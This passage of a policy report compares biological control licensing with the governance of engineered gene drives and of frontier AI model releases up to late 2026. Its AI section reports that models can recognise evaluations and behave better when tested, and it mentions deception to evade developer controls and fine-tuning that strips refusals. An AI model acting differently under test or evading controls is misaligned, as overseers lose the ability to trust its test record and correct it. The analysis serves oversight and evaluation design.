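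With the original values of *B* and *H*, the first year of extra tests is worthwhile only if *p* is above about 2.6 per cent. The recorded rate of serious direct harm is 0.8 per cent, so the extra year would not be justified for a typical agent, but it could be for one that develops on a threatened plant in the laboratory. *H* is the hardest value to choose because people disagree about how much weight to give the loss of Pitcher's thistle. If *H* is high enough, almost any useful test is worth the delay.

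### Slow approvals and falling releases

Cullen and colleagues compare five to ten years for an American approval with two for an Australian one. The American figure is one specialist's estimate from 2022. It is consistent with the eight years APHIS took over the first knotweed psyllids and the five it took over the Murakami population. Testing and permitting an agent takes 3 to 15 years and costs $1 million to $2 million, according to Undark.

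Some extra American caution is reasonable, because North America has more native plants closely related to its weeds. Among releases that led to non-target attack, 87 per cent of those in North America affected native plants, compared with 48 per cent in Australia. But caution cannot explain all of the delay. APHIS took more than three years to approve the Murakami psyllids after a comment period in which nobody objected. If nobody was gathering new evidence in that time, the wait delayed any benefits without making the release safer.

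Fungi may be an even clearer case of too much caution. The same specialist told Cullen and colleagues that the United States effectively no longer considers fungi for weed control. Australia has released 14 plant pathogens since 1984, and they have succeeded more often than insects. Worldwide, only one of the 29 fungi in the 2019 review was recorded attacking a non-target plant in the field.

Regulation only partly explains the fall in releases. Schwarzländer and colleagues found that the number of agents released in the five most active regions peaked in the 1990s and then declined continuously up to 2012. In Australia, one of the five, funding seems to have mattered more than regulation. Approvals there are fairly quick, but weed programmes went from employing the equivalent of 33 full-time scientists in the early 1990s to only 7.5 in 2013. After the federal government provided new money,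 staffing recovered to nearly its old level, and by 2020–2022 another 25 agents were in testing, awaiting a decision or approved for release.

American researchers were also submitting few petitions. The Weed Science Society of America has a seat on the Technical Advisory Group, and its committee report, WSSA (2020), lists only two petitions for that year. The society supported both without reservation. The shortage could reflect a lack of funding, but researchers may also avoid projects that they expect to spend years under review.

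Collecting agents abroad has also become harder. Hoelmer, of the US Department of Agriculture, describes increasingly complex national rules on who may take genetic resources, including live insects, out of a country and how to share the benefits. Faster approval at home would not change those rules.

### Proposed changes

In *A benefit–risk analysis for biological control introductions* (2024), Heimpel and colleagues propose that regulators compare an agent's benefits and risks directly, measuring both by their effects on native biodiversity. Regulators would weigh the native species the agent might harm against those that would gain from control of the pest. This would address a gap, because in 2014 APHIS had no mandate to weigh an agent's benefits against its risks to crops or endangered species. But it would not settle a dispute between farmers and beekeepers, whose gains and losses are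 mostly financial.

The Department of Agriculture's 2026 rules require officials to compare the effects of acting with those of not acting, and the planned revision of ISPM 3 would have importers document benefits. Neither specifies how much harm would be acceptable in return for controlling a serious weed.

The 2014 paper also recommended that APHIS give more weight to open-field and choice tests, which would have helped the case for the starthistle weevil. But the 2019 review, which has two authors in common with it, found a weakness in relying on choice tests alone. It found only four cases in which an agent attacked a plant that researchers had tested and considered safe, and in two of those cases they had run only choice tests. It therefore recommends no-choice tests as the main way to find out which plants an agent can use. A regulator could use no-choice tests to identify the plants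 at risk, then field evidence to judge how great the risk is.

There is a good case for shortening the time applications spend waiting, since this need not remove any tests. New Zealand decides within about five months of receiving a complete application and still notifies the public, so a fast decision does not require excluding objectors. APHIS now posts petitions for 30 days of comment after an advisory group has recommended them. This could bring out objections earlier, which would have helped the beekeepers in the knotweed case.

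The 2014 paper also proposed a standard system for publishing monitoring results, which would help show whether the present rules are too strict. The surveys would still need funding. Heimpel told Undark that money is easier to find while a species is still a pest than after an agent has controlled it, and Kayri Havens of the Chicago Botanic Garden said that American science was facing many budget cuts.

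## Gene drives: biological control rules applied to engineered organisms

A gene drive is a genetic element that more than half of a carrier's offspring inherit, so a small release can spread it through a wild population. Researchers hope to use engineered drives against malaria mosquitoes, crop pests and invasive mammals. Some of these drives would sustain themselves and, like established biological control agents, would be very hard to recall. Several expert groups have proposed assessing them in ways similar to those used for biological control agents. By the end of November 2026, no government was known to have approved an open release of any organism carrying an engineered gene drive.

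### How a homing drive spreads

Most animals carry their chromosomes in pairs and pass on one of each pair at random. A gene on only one chromosome of a pair therefore reaches about half the offspring. A homing drive changes this by copying itself onto the other chromosome. It contains a gene for a DNA-cutting enzyme, usually Cas9, and a guide molecule that directs the enzyme to one site. In the cells that produce eggs and sperm, the enzyme cuts the partner chromosome at that site. The cell then repairs the cut using the intact chromosome as a template, which copies the drive across. GeneBites' *Decoding Life* (2026) gives the resulting inheritance rate as more than 90 per cent.

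Suppose the copying works 90 per cent of the time, and a mosquito with one copy of the drive mates with a wild one. Of 100 offspring, 50 inherit the drive in the ordinary way. The other 50 would normally have missed it, but 45 of them receive a chromosome onto which the drive has copied itself, so 95 inherit it in all. If *q* is the share of gene copies in the population that carry the drive, mating is random and the drive does its carriers no harm, the share in the next generation is:

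*q* + 0.9 × *q* × (1 − *q*)

| Generation | Share carrying the drive |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1% |
| 2 | 3.6% |
| 4 | 12% |
| 6 | 37% |
| 8 | 80% |
| 10 | 99% |

An ordinary gene with no effect on survival would stay at about 1 per cent. Mosquitoes can go through ten generations in less than a year, though a drive would spread more slowly through scattered villages than through one well-mixed population.

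A drive can also spread while harming its carriers. In this example, a rare drive becomes more common as long as its carriers leave at least 53 per cent as many offspring as wild mosquitoes do. Researchers can therefore use a drive to spread a gene that damages the population. Kyrou, Hammond and colleagues (2018), at Imperial College London, built one for *Anopheles gambiae*, a major African malaria mosquito. It disrupts *doublesex*, a gene needed for female development. Females with one copy of the drive can still breed, but females with two are sterile and cannot bite. The drive reached every mosquito in two caged populations within 7 to 11 generations, and both populations collapsed.

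Other drives would change the mosquitoes without killing them. Dickson Lwetoijera of Tanzania's Ifakara Health Institute told a conference in June 2026 that his project aims to make mosquitoes unable to carry or transmit malaria parasites, according to allAfrica's *Tanzanian Researchers Adopt Gene Drive Technology As a Promising Tool Against Malaria* (2026).

Self-sustaining drives like the *doublesex* one need no further releases once they have begun to spread. Self-limiting designs, such as split drives, eventually fade out. In a split drive, the Cas9 gene sits elsewhere in the genome, where only half the offspring inherit it, and as Cas9 becomes rare, the rest of the drive stops copying itself. Threshold drives are an intermediate design that can persist where people release them in large numbers, but a few stray insects cannot establish them elsewhere.

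Many engineered insects have no gene drive. The mosquitoes that the company Oxitec has released in Djibouti carry a gene that kills their daughters, so the gene disappears unless people keep releasing more. LSHTM's *New study to evaluate genetically modified mosquitoes for malaria control in Djibouti* describes a study meant to inform larger trials of genetically modified mosquitoes. Approving such an insect is a poor precedent for approving a self-sustaining drive, because a regulator who regrets approving the insect can stop the releases.

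### What the proposals borrow

The US National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine (2016), in *Gene Drives on the Horizon*, concluded that there was not enough evidence to support releasing gene drive organisms. They did support laboratory research and highly controlled field trials, and recommended testing in phases. The World Health Organization (2021), in the second edition of its *Guidance Framework for Testing of Genetically Modified Mosquitoes*, describes four phases:

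1. Researchers study the mosquitoes in laboratories and indoor cages.
2. They run field trials in which cages or geography confine the mosquitoes.
3. They make open releases, starting small and growing in size and duration.
4. After wider use begins, they monitor safety and effectiveness.

Developers should meet safety and efficacy criteria before moving to the next phase. The sequence resembles a biological control agent's path from quarantine to a few release sites and then to redistribution, but with more formal stopping points.

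Host-range testing needs more adaptation. A mosquito with a drive does not eat anything new, so feeding tests are of little use. A drive could enter another species mainly through interbreeding. An assessor would begin with the target's closest relatives, as with a weed agent, but would ask whether they produce fertile offspring with the target and whether they have the DNA sequence that the drive cuts. The National Academies discussed Palmer amaranth, a weed in American crop fields. People grow related amaranths for food in Mexico, South America, India and China, and a drive that suppressed the weed might reach those crops through pollen.

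Part of the risk to non-target species is easier to assess for a gene drive than for an insect, because checking DNA sequences is easier than testing diet, but rare events matter more. An insect's occasional feeding on a native plant usually ends when its numbers fall, whereas one fertile hybrid could carry a self-sustaining drive into a new species. Spread to a related species is not always harmful, because some relatives are also targets of disease control. *Anopheles gambiae*, for example, can interbreed with other mosquitoes that also transmit malaria.

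Specialists in biological control disagree more about how far their experience applies to gene drives than about whether to use it. Romeis, Collatz and colleagues (2020) argued in *The value of existing regulatory frameworks for the environmental risk assessment of agricultural pest control using gene drives* that assessors can build on existing regulatory frameworks. EFSA reached a more qualified conclusion in its 2020 opinion on insects with engineered gene drives. It judged its existing guidance on genetically modified animals adequate as a basis but insufficient by itself, and called for further guidance in specific areas.

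The National Academies also recommended ecological risk assessment, which traces how a release could cause harm, estimates the probabilities and compares alternatives. They considered it better suited to gene drives than the environmental assessments that US law usually requires. A working group's paper, *Pathway to Deployment of Gene Drive Mosquitoes as a Potential Biocontrol Tool* (James, Collins and colleagues, 2018), proposed that before a field release, developers should show that the modified mosquitoes will do no more harm to human health than unmodified ones, and no more harm to ecosystems than conventional mosquito control.

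This is a sensible standard for malaria, which kills around 600,000 people a year and which many countries already fight with insecticides. But a government might be unable to stop a gene drive, while it could stop using an insecticide when something better came along. The drive would therefore be the riskier choice even if the two did equal harm each year.

James and colleagues also urged African governments to coordinate their reviews, because the mosquitoes will cross borders. Bargaining should be easier than it would have been between Nevis and Mexico, since neighbouring countries with malaria would share the benefits. It could still fail if one government distrusted the technology. In November, SciDev.Net's *Malaria control* (2026) still raised the question of who would control the rules and risks in Africa.

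Treaty law leaves much the same gap as the plant health rules. The Cartagena Protocol, a treaty on engineered organisms under the Convention on Biological Diversity, requires an exporter to obtain a country's consent before first sending it an organism for release. If an organism released at home may spread and do significant harm abroad, the releasing government must notify and consult the countries at risk. This duty is firmer than the one in ISPM 3, but it does not give those countries a veto. The United States and Australia have not joined the protocol.

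### When a field trial is already a release

Staged testing depends on small trials staying small. Noble, Adlam and colleagues (2018) concluded from mathematical models that existing self-sustaining drives would probably be highly invasive, and that a few escaped animals could spread one to connected populations. If so, a trial may move from the second of WHO's phases to the third without anyone deciding that it should.

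Researchers could choose an isolated island for a trial, but it is easy to overestimate how isolated a site is. Huestis, Dao and colleagues (2019) used nets on tethered balloons in Mali to catch malaria mosquitoes 40 to 290 metres above the ground, where the wind could carry them hundreds of kilometres. A trial in one West African country could therefore spread engineered mosquitoes to several others, whether or not they had approved it.

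Think Global Health's *As Malaria Spreads, Africa Needs Data on Gene-Edited Mosquitos* argues that countries need evidence to weigh the benefits against the risks. Countries do need it, but the most useful evidence would come from the open releases they are deciding whether to approve. Large indoor cages can show whether a drive suppresses mosquitoes under fairly realistic conditions. Split drives and strains without a drive can show how modified insects survive and mate outdoors. None of these can show how a complete drive would behave across a region over many years.

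A regulator should therefore treat approval of the first open trial of a self-sustaining drive as the final decision on release. Before that trial, the applicant would need to supply the evidence for a full release, and countries within the drive's likely range would need to respond. Self-limiting drives could still go through the phases in the intended order.

### When the target is the species at risk

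A classical agent usually targets a foreign species, and some of the target population normally survives because the agent runs short of food, as the cactus moth did in Australia. A suppression drive does not have this limit. It might still fail to eliminate its target, because mutations can stop the enzyme from recognising the cutting site and wild insects can recolonise empty areas, but regulators cannot use either process to choose the final density.

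Some developers aim to reduce an insect population without eliminating it. Chen Xiaoguang of Southern Medical University in China is developing a drive that turns female *Aedes albopictus*, a mosquito that spreads dengue, into males. According to Yangcheng Evening News' *Scientist halts mosquito disease transmission by genetically turning females into males* (2026), more than 75 per cent of offspring inherit the drive, and laboratory data indicate that it could cut a population by 90 per cent by the tenth generation. Chen says the aim is to reduce mosquito density enough to prevent large outbreaks. A regulator would need to know what would stop the decline at that level.

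*Anopheles gambiae* is native to Africa, so the assessment should cover the effects of losing the mosquito itself. Collins, Bonds and colleagues (2019) reviewed the animals that eat the mosquito or compete with it and found none known to depend on it. Even an East African jumping spider that prefers blood-filled mosquitoes eats other prey. The researchers had links to Target Malaria, a research consortium led from Imperial College that is developing gene drives against the mosquito. Their conclusion is plausible because these mosquitoes share their habitat with many other insects, but few field studies have tested it.

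The problem is worse for invasive mammals. Brushtail possums damage forests in New Zealand but are native to Australia, where the law protects them. Webber, Raghu and Edwards (2015), of CSIRO, asked whether a gene drive would be a "biocontrol silver bullet or global conservation threat", because a drive released against an invasive species could spread back to that species' home range. Such a drive could pass every test on other species and still endanger possums in Australia. Border controls might not prevent this. In 1997, New Zealand farmers smuggled in a rabbit virus that the government had refused to approve.

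Sudweeks, Hollingsworth and colleagues (2019) suggested a technical solution for islands, which is to design the drive to cut only a DNA sequence that every member of the island population has but many animals elsewhere lack. The applicant could then test the drive's specificity by sampling the population in the country of origin, which would give that country something definite to check. This would be a good reason to involve the country early, as the narrower consent rule for biological control would require.

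### Undoing one drive with another

Esvelt, Smidler and colleagues (2014) proposed that if a gene drive caused harm, a second drive could overwrite it. Developers sometimes present these reversal drives as a safeguard, but each would be another engineered organism spreading through the same wild population. It would need its own assessment, and a neighbour could object to it separately. It would also leave engineered DNA behind and could not restore a population that had already disappeared.

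A countermeasure released against a gene drive might not remove it. Vella, Gunning and colleagues (2017) modelled several countermeasures and found that some would leave the original drive, the countermeasure and the wild gene in circulation together.

Approving a second organism can take years, as with the wasp proposed against the cactus moth, but a gene drive could spread through a mosquito population in far less time. If an application relies on a reversal drive, the regulator should assess that drive before approving the original drive, and should treat the release as reversible only if tests show that the reversal drive works.

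Monitoring is one part of the biological control model that should work better for gene drives, because a genetic test can identify the drive in a single trapped insect. With a conventional agent, a botanist may have to work out which of several insects damaged a plant.

### What governments have decided

In November 2018 the parties to the Convention on Biological Diversity declined to ban gene drives. Their Decision 14/19 calls on governments to take a precautionary approach and to consider releases, including experimental ones, only after case-by-case risk assessments and with measures in place to limit harm. Where appropriate, the free, prior and informed consent of indigenous peoples and local communities who might be affected, or the equivalent under national law, must also have been "sought or obtained".

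Grens, in *No Ban on Gene Drives*, reported that some people read the wording as permission to proceed and others as a restriction. CBD Alliance argues in *Target 17* (2022), a campaigners' paper, that consent to the use of gene drive organisms must be obtained at the global level. The consent clause is much weaker than that. It does not clearly create a veto, because a government that asks a community and is refused has still "sought" consent.

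In 2024, governments adopted guidance on assessing the risks of organisms with engineered gene drives. In its *Outcome Statement UN Convention on Biological Diversity* (2024), the Outreach Network for Gene Drive Research, a coalition that supports the research, called the outcome a turning point. The guidance gives national authorities a common reference, but they do not have to follow it.

Negotiations before the convention's October 2026 meeting in Yerevan, Armenia, dealt with synthetic biology more broadly. The August draft decision, *Synthetic biology* (Convention on Biological Diversity, 2026), still left open whether governments would adopt a plan for training and technology-sharing or merely take note of it. Third World Network (2026), a critic of the technology, complained that there had been too little time to resolve major differences. Target Malaria's *CBD SBSTTA-28* emphasised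 delegates' support for case-by-case assessment, which the consortium favours, but acknowledged disagreements over precaution.

Governments approved all the major texts in Yerevan, according to Carbon Brief's *COP17* (2026). The CBD Secretariat's *UN Biodiversity Conference charts Yerevan Pathway to accelerate global action for nature* (2026) lists decisions on synthetic biology and on risk assessment of engineered organisms. It does not mention gene drives or announce a moratorium, so the 2018 conditions still appear to be the main international statement on releases.

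EnviroNews Nigeria's *Reactions as IUCN Congress votes to adopt Policy on Synthetic Biology* reports that the International Union for Conservation of Nature (IUCN), whose members include governments and conservation groups, rejected a moratorium on genetically engineering wild species in 2025 and adopted a policy on synthetic biology. Even the Outreach Network for Gene Drive Research, a research coalition, said the policy was "not a blanket endorsement" in its *Outcome Statement IUCN World Conservation Congress 2025* (2025). IUCN does not license releases, so the vote neither permits nor forbids one.

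In December 2024, New Zealand's government introduced a Gene Technology Bill to move engineered organisms out of the 1996 Act and under a new regulator, with requirements that depended on risk. It was modelled on Australian gene technology law, under which the regulator assesses risks to people and the environment but does not weigh benefits. The bill then stalled. In June 2026, Newstalk ZB's *Industry observers warn NZ is lagging behind amidst gene-tech indecision* reported frustration at the delay, and on 28 September, *BioTech New Zealand launches engineering biology group* (Sugue, 2026) still described regulation as behind other countries'. The bill does not seem to have passed before that year's election, so anyone who wanted to release a gene drive possum would still need approval under the 1996 Act.

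Burkina Faso had gone further than most countries with staged testing. Target Malaria released sterile genetically modified male mosquitoes there in 2019 to study how they survived and dispersed. In August 2025, the national biosafety agency approved the release of a second strain, which produces mostly male offspring, and Target Malaria released it that month. Neither strain had a gene drive. Local campaigners opposed the project, and on 22 August the government ordered all of Target Malaria's activities in the country to stop and its mosquitoes to be destroyed.

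The consortium had obtained the permits and spent years seeking agreement from nearby villages, but neither protected it when the national government changed its position. The order could take effect because the released mosquitoes could not sustain the modification in the wild. If they had carried a self-sustaining drive, the government could have closed the laboratory, but the drive might already have been spreading through Burkina Faso and towards its neighbours.

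## Autonomous AI: what release licensing offers and where it fails

A developer that hosts an AI model on its own computers can withdraw it by cutting off users' access. If the developer instead releases an open-weight model, anyone can download its parameters, the numbers that determine how it behaves, and nobody can then recall the copies. In this respect, an open-weight release is more like releasing a self-sustaining gene drive than like releasing Burkina Faso's mosquitoes.

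An AI agent is software that uses a model to pursue a goal through many steps, such as searching the web, running code and sending messages, without a person directing each one. A released insect also acts without direction, and usually cannot be recalled. An agent that runs on an open-weight model usually cannot be recalled either, but a provider can shut down an agent that runs on a model it hosts. Neither kind of agent breeds as an insect does. People normally have to copy the model and pay for the hardware to run it, so an old copy does no harm once nobody wants to run it.

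In Washington, the usual comparison is with medicines. According to NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight*, the idea of an "FDA for AI", named after the US drug regulator, had been circulating there for weeks before June 2026. OpenAI once openly advocated licensing for powerful models, according to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*. The feature-by-feature comparison with biological control below is original to this report.

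### Who decides on a release in late 2026

AI developers still make most release decisions themselves, acting as both applicant and regulator. Before a release, a leading company tests its model for dangerous abilities, such as helping people make weapons or break into computers. It compares the results with thresholds it set itself and publishes a summary called a system card.

Since August 2025, the European Union's AI Act has required developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. Developers do not need permission to release a model, but the European Commission can order them to restrict or withdraw it afterwards.

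American states also rely mainly on disclosure. By June 2026, three had laws regulating frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable models, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). Carnegie Endowment (2025) linked the emphasis on transparency to the controversy over an earlier California bill, which relied more on liability. California's SB 53 makes the largest developers publish their safety plans. The state can enforce these plans, but it does not decide whether a model is safe enough to release.

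The federal government has no licensing law, yet in 2026 it began to control individual releases. On 2 June, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026). It directed security agencies to build a classified test of models' cyber abilities and to design a voluntary framework. Under the framework, a developer can give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, whom the government helps to select. Under section 3(c), nothing in that part of the order authorises mandatory licensing.

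Ten days later the Commerce Department applied export controls to two Anthropic models, Fable and Mythos, and the public lost access to them, according to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. On 26 June OpenAI limited its new GPT-5.6 models to a small group of partners at the government's request, and the administration cleared a broad launch 12 days later. *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026) reports that a White House official denied that the government approves private companies' releases. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) nevertheless calls the arrangement an involuntary preapproval regime, which seems a fair description of what happened to GPT-5.6.

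The companies have also made voluntary promises. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* describes a pact on audits and internal controls that six of them signed in September. Stan's (2026) *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* reports that they have since agreed to hire external auditors by 31 December and to have minimum internal standards in place by 31 January 2027. They have set no deadline for the auditors to finish their work.

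Three bills in Congress would go further. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, *The strongest AI bills yet*, 2026). None had become law by 4 December.

| Matter | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act | Revised FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before release | Developer needs approval | Model must meet government standards, and the Commerce Secretary can block it | No binding federal safety standards, but the government can block a dangerous model |
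| Who tests | Independent verifiers | Government evaluators inside companies | Independent verifiers |
| Status | Senator Schiff announced it on 3 December | Discussion draft, with one Republican backer | New version of a bill from July |

LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* listing showed the July version of the bill still before House committees. None of the three current bills would override stronger state laws, but Stan (2026) reported in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that Senate negotiators were working in September on a draft that would have done so.

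### The burden of proof

When the evidence is poor, an approval rule holds a release until the regulator is satisfied, while a power to block lets it go ahead unless an official finds a danger in time. Biological control regimes require approval because a mistaken release is usually permanent. The same reason applies to open-weight models, but it is weaker for hosted models, which a developer can withdraw.

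An approval rule also needs a regulator that can do the work. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) warns that a release requirement will bind only as far as the capacity of CAISI, the federal centre that evaluates AI models, allows. If CAISI had too few staff, applications would either wait, as the Murakami psyllids seem to have done, or pass after a superficial check. The institute adds that because there are only about five frontier laboratories, government testing could be faster and more independent than a new industry of private assessors. This is a good argument for the SAFE AI Act's approach, because private verifiers would probably depend on repeat business from the same few companies unless somebody else chose and paid them.

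### Purpose, and harms that rule a release out

Under Australia's 1984 Act, authorities decide whether a weed should be a target before anyone assesses whether a particular insect is safe. This separation doesn't work for a general-purpose model, which has no single target, but it could work for particular uses of AI agents. A government could first hear from the people affected and decide whether AI agents should, say, handle loan applications or run power stations, then assess each product only on whether it does the job safely. The EU's AI Act comes close to this, since its rules for high-risk uses are separate from its rules for general-purpose models. Decisions about permitted uses would be hard to enforce for open-weight models, because whoever downloads one chooses what to use it for.

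Minimum standards carry over to AI more easily. New Zealand's law lists harms that no benefit can outweigh, and an AI law could do the same, for example by forbidding the release of a model that gives untrained people substantial help in making a biological weapon. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and allied groups told Senate leaders in September that the government, rather than companies, must set binding standards.

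The executive order's threshold is a poor substitute because it is classified and covers only cyber abilities. Officials have reason to keep the test questions secret, since a developer could train a model to pass them and an attacker could learn from them, but they could still publish the standard itself. Without a public standard, neither a rejected company nor its competitors can tell whether the government treats applicants alike. Axios' *AI+ Government* described federal practice in June as case-by-case interventions without clear rules.

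### Who can object

In New Zealand anyone can force a hearing on releasing an insect, but nobody outside government and the AI companies has a comparable right over a model. Officials completed the federal framework in August. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) noted in October that the framework was still unpublished and that it was unclear which models it covered.

Full hearings on every model would be impractical, and some test results would help attackers. But the most useful objections to biological control releases have often concerned facts the applicant did not know, such as which native fish spawn among a weed. Hospital managers or bank security staff may know similar things about the systems an AI agent would enter. A regulator could ask them about a category of use once, well before any model is ready, and consider their answers in each later decision. The July version of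 the FRONTIER Act offered the public less. *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026) describes a report on the model's capabilities and risks, which the developer could publish on the day of release.

The right to challenge a restriction in court also matters. The Center for American Progress wants any federal restriction on a model to come with public disclosure and judicial review. New Zealand's limited appeals suggest that a court could check whether the regulator applied its published standard and explained its decision, without repeating the tests.

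### Staged release and monitoring

Staged release suits hosted models better than it suits insects, which may not stay at the chosen sites. A developer can limit a hosted model to named users, widen access as evidence accumulates, and restrict it again if something goes wrong. The GPT-5.6 preview worked this way.

Early access can also reduce the danger before a model's general release. If hospitals and banks use the model to find and repair weaknesses in their software, attackers will find fewer of them after the release. This is like planting willows before the beetles reach the tamarisk. The executive order's trusted partners serve this purpose. However, being selected gives partners a commercial and perhaps a political advantage, so the selection criteria should be public.

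The first public download of an open-weight model is effectively its full release, as the first open trial of a self-sustaining gene drive would be. A developer can run the model as a hosted service for some months before publishing the weights. This would show how ordinary users behave, but not what people could do after removing the safeguards.

AI models may also cause harm before they are released. American law requires a permit to bring a foreign insect even into quarantine, but an AI company can create a model and use it internally without anyone's permission. Americans for Responsible Innovation and its co-signatories complained that companies had not been fully open about losing control of unreleased models. Under the SAFE AI Act, evaluators would also test models before internal use, which makes it closer to the insect rules than a law that covers only public release.

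A hosted model should be easier to monitor than a biological control agent, because its developer can record what people ask and what the AI agent does. But the developer has the same conflict of interest as researchers who look for damage from their own insect, and more money at stake. The July FRONTIER bill addressed this with compulsory incident reports and penalties of up to $1 million per violation per day. That duty is stronger than any New Zealand can attach to a full approval or APHIS attached to the psyllid, but nobody can apply it to people who run an open-weight model privately.

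### Other countries

The Nevis problem, in which one government's approval exposes its neighbours, is more extreme for autonomous AI. Officials could have listed the islands nearest to Nevis, but an open-weight model can reach almost every country on the day of its release. A hosted AI agent running in a country that permits it can also attack computers abroad. Requiring consent from every country at risk would therefore give nearly every government a veto.

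A government can try to keep out a foreign AI service. The James Madison Institute points out that China's government already decides which AI products its citizens can use. This resembles the right to refuse imports under the plant protection treaty, and it has the same limit, because keeping a model out doesn't protect a country from people who use it elsewhere.

In June 2026 foreigners had the opposite complaint. They lost access to Fable 5, a service they had no part in regulating, through an American action that Brennan Center (2026) described as a ban on its use by foreigners. *A Voluntary Licensing Framework for Frontier AI* (Reddy) considers how such control affects other countries' access and independence. The narrower rule suggested for insects, with early notice and tests of risks that the neighbour names, would help here. A developer could give other governments time to repair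 their systems before a launch. Conner notes that it is unclear whether the American framework allows companies to share models with foreign governments.

### Legal immunity after approval

Australia protects an approved release from most lawsuits because a few landholders had been able to halt a national programme. The case for giving AI companies the same protection is much weaker. They expect to profit from a release and can insure against losses, whereas a public institute usually earns nothing from releasing an insect. They also keep control of a hosted model, so the threat of damages gives them a reason to keep improving it after approval.

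The SAFE AI Act would do the opposite of the Australian rule and make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. The Institute for Security and Technology argues for liability for severe harms with no blanket safe harbour, though it notes that nobody has yet turned this principle into a workable standard. The Australian rule's exception for known effects that the authority did not consider deserves copying. An AI law could allow a limited defence for risks the developer had fully disclosed, but none for risks it had concealed.

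### What a test can establish

Host-specificity testing works because an insect's diet changes slowly. Even so, assumptions about where the tamarisk leaf beetle could live failed within a few years. An AI model's behaviour can change within hours. New instructions may give it a different goal, and a new tool may let it spend money when it could previously only write text. Fine-tuning, which is further training on new examples, can remove its tendency to refuse dangerous requests. The AI agent in use may therefore differ from the approved model more than two populations of the same psyllid differ from each other.

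Regulators would need to decide which changes require a new application. The July FRONTIER bill applied to models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. That total included any later fine-tuning by the developer (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, *The FRONTIER Act*, 2026). Counting fine-tuning makes it harder to avoid the law by splitting training into stages, but the number of operations is a poor measure of how much a model has changed, because a small amount of fine-tuning can alter its behaviour a great deal. The bill separately required a new report for a "substantially modified" model, but left the criteria to a regulator that did not yet exist (*The FRONTIER Act Barely Creates Its Implementing Office*).

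For AI agents, it would make sense to approve a combination of model, tools and permissions. A company could then freely change the wording of its instructions but would need a new assessment before letting the agent move money. This works only when somebody controls the combination. After an open-weight release, an assessor has to assume that users will remove the safeguards and add whatever tools they can.

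Experiments published in 2025 found that leading models could also often distinguish test scenarios from real use. Developers' system cards from 2025 and 2026 recorded models remarking that they were probably in a test, and some behaved better when they thought so. New York and California have anticipated something similar. Their laws count a model's use of deception to evade its developer's controls as a critical safety incident, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*.

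A model that recognises a test is likely to look safer than it is. This error is worse than the usual one in cage tests, which is to overstate the danger from an insect.

A clean test record is weaker evidence of good behaviour if an AI agent recognises the tests and behaves better in them. Suppose an agent completes 1,000 test tasks without misbehaving. If the tasks represent its ordinary work, its true rate of misbehaviour is probably below 0.3 per cent, because at any higher rate the chance of a clean record would be less than one in 20. This upper limit is roughly three divided by the number of tests. Now suppose the agent recognises 900 of the tasks as tests and behaves unusually well in them. Only the other 100 are informative, so the limit rises to 3 per cent. If it recognises them all, the clean record is no evidence about its behaviour elsewhere, and more tests of the same kind will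 not help.

An AI agent that misbehaves in only 0.3 per cent of tasks could still do so 3,000 times a day if it carries out a million tasks daily. Most of those incidents might be trivial, but a test with 1,000 tasks could easily miss a rare and serious one.

Assessors can respond by making tests more realistic, examining the model's internal activity for signs that it has recognised a test, and monitoring how it behaves with a limited group of real users. Monitoring real use is the most convincing method because it does not depend on making a test pass for real use. Only a hosted release allows this monitoring without giving up control of the model.

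### Months instead of years

American approval of the first knotweed psyllids took eight years, and the insect was still useful at the end. An AI model would be obsolete after that long. Its developer would have replaced it many times, and the tests would no longer cover the dangers that mattered.

The executive order gives the government up to 30 days to review a model, but that is enough only if the regulator has already written its standards and tests. Most of the SAFE AI Act would not apply for 18 months, which Hashim and colleagues consider its biggest problem. The Commerce Secretary could, however, issue emergency halting orders almost immediately. The bill would also let officials limit how fast companies increase their models' capabilities. Biological control law includes no such limit, because researchers cannot breed a much more powerful insect every few months.

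Competition makes delay more costly to the applicant. Public institutes and farmers' groups propose most biological control agents, and few of these applicants lose customers while they wait. An AI company may lose customers to a rival whose model is already on sale, so it has more reason to press for weak rules and to present its results favourably. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, argues that a draft bill Anthropic circulated would make it legally harder to stop the release of a dangerous model.

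The government has interests of its own. APHIS promotes biological control as well as regulating it, but this seldom leads it to favour one applicant over another. The Defense Department buys AI services and has been in a legal fight with Anthropic since February, while another department decides whether foreigners may use the company's models. Even if the June controls were justified, Anthropic has reason to doubt that it will get a neutral decision.

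### Models that nobody can withdraw

The export controls of June 2026 showed that a government can remove a hosted model from public use very quickly, which no agency has been able to do with an insect that had spread. A bill introduced in July would make this power explicit by letting the Department of Homeland Security order a company to shut a model down in certain emergencies, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026). A shutdown cannot undo a theft or cyberattack that an AI agent has already carried out, and it may hurt hospitals or businesses that rely on the service. It also works only if the developer holds the only copies of the model, so poor security could make the release irreversible.

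An order to stop hosting an open-weight model would have roughly the same effect as APHIS's 2010 memo on the tamarisk beetle. Law-abiding companies would comply, but copies would remain on other people's computers. The developer could publish a safer version, but nobody would have to install it.

Irreversible release also has benefits, as when an insect keeps controlling a weed without further expense. Researchers can study an open-weight model in detail, and its users do not depend on a company that may raise prices or a government that may cut them off. The people who lost Fable in June had reason to value that independence. The harm from a released model may also fade, as an insect's usually does not, if defenders get better models and repair the weaknesses the old one could exploit. This is less likely to help against biological weapons, because protecting people against a new disease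 takes longer than repairing software.

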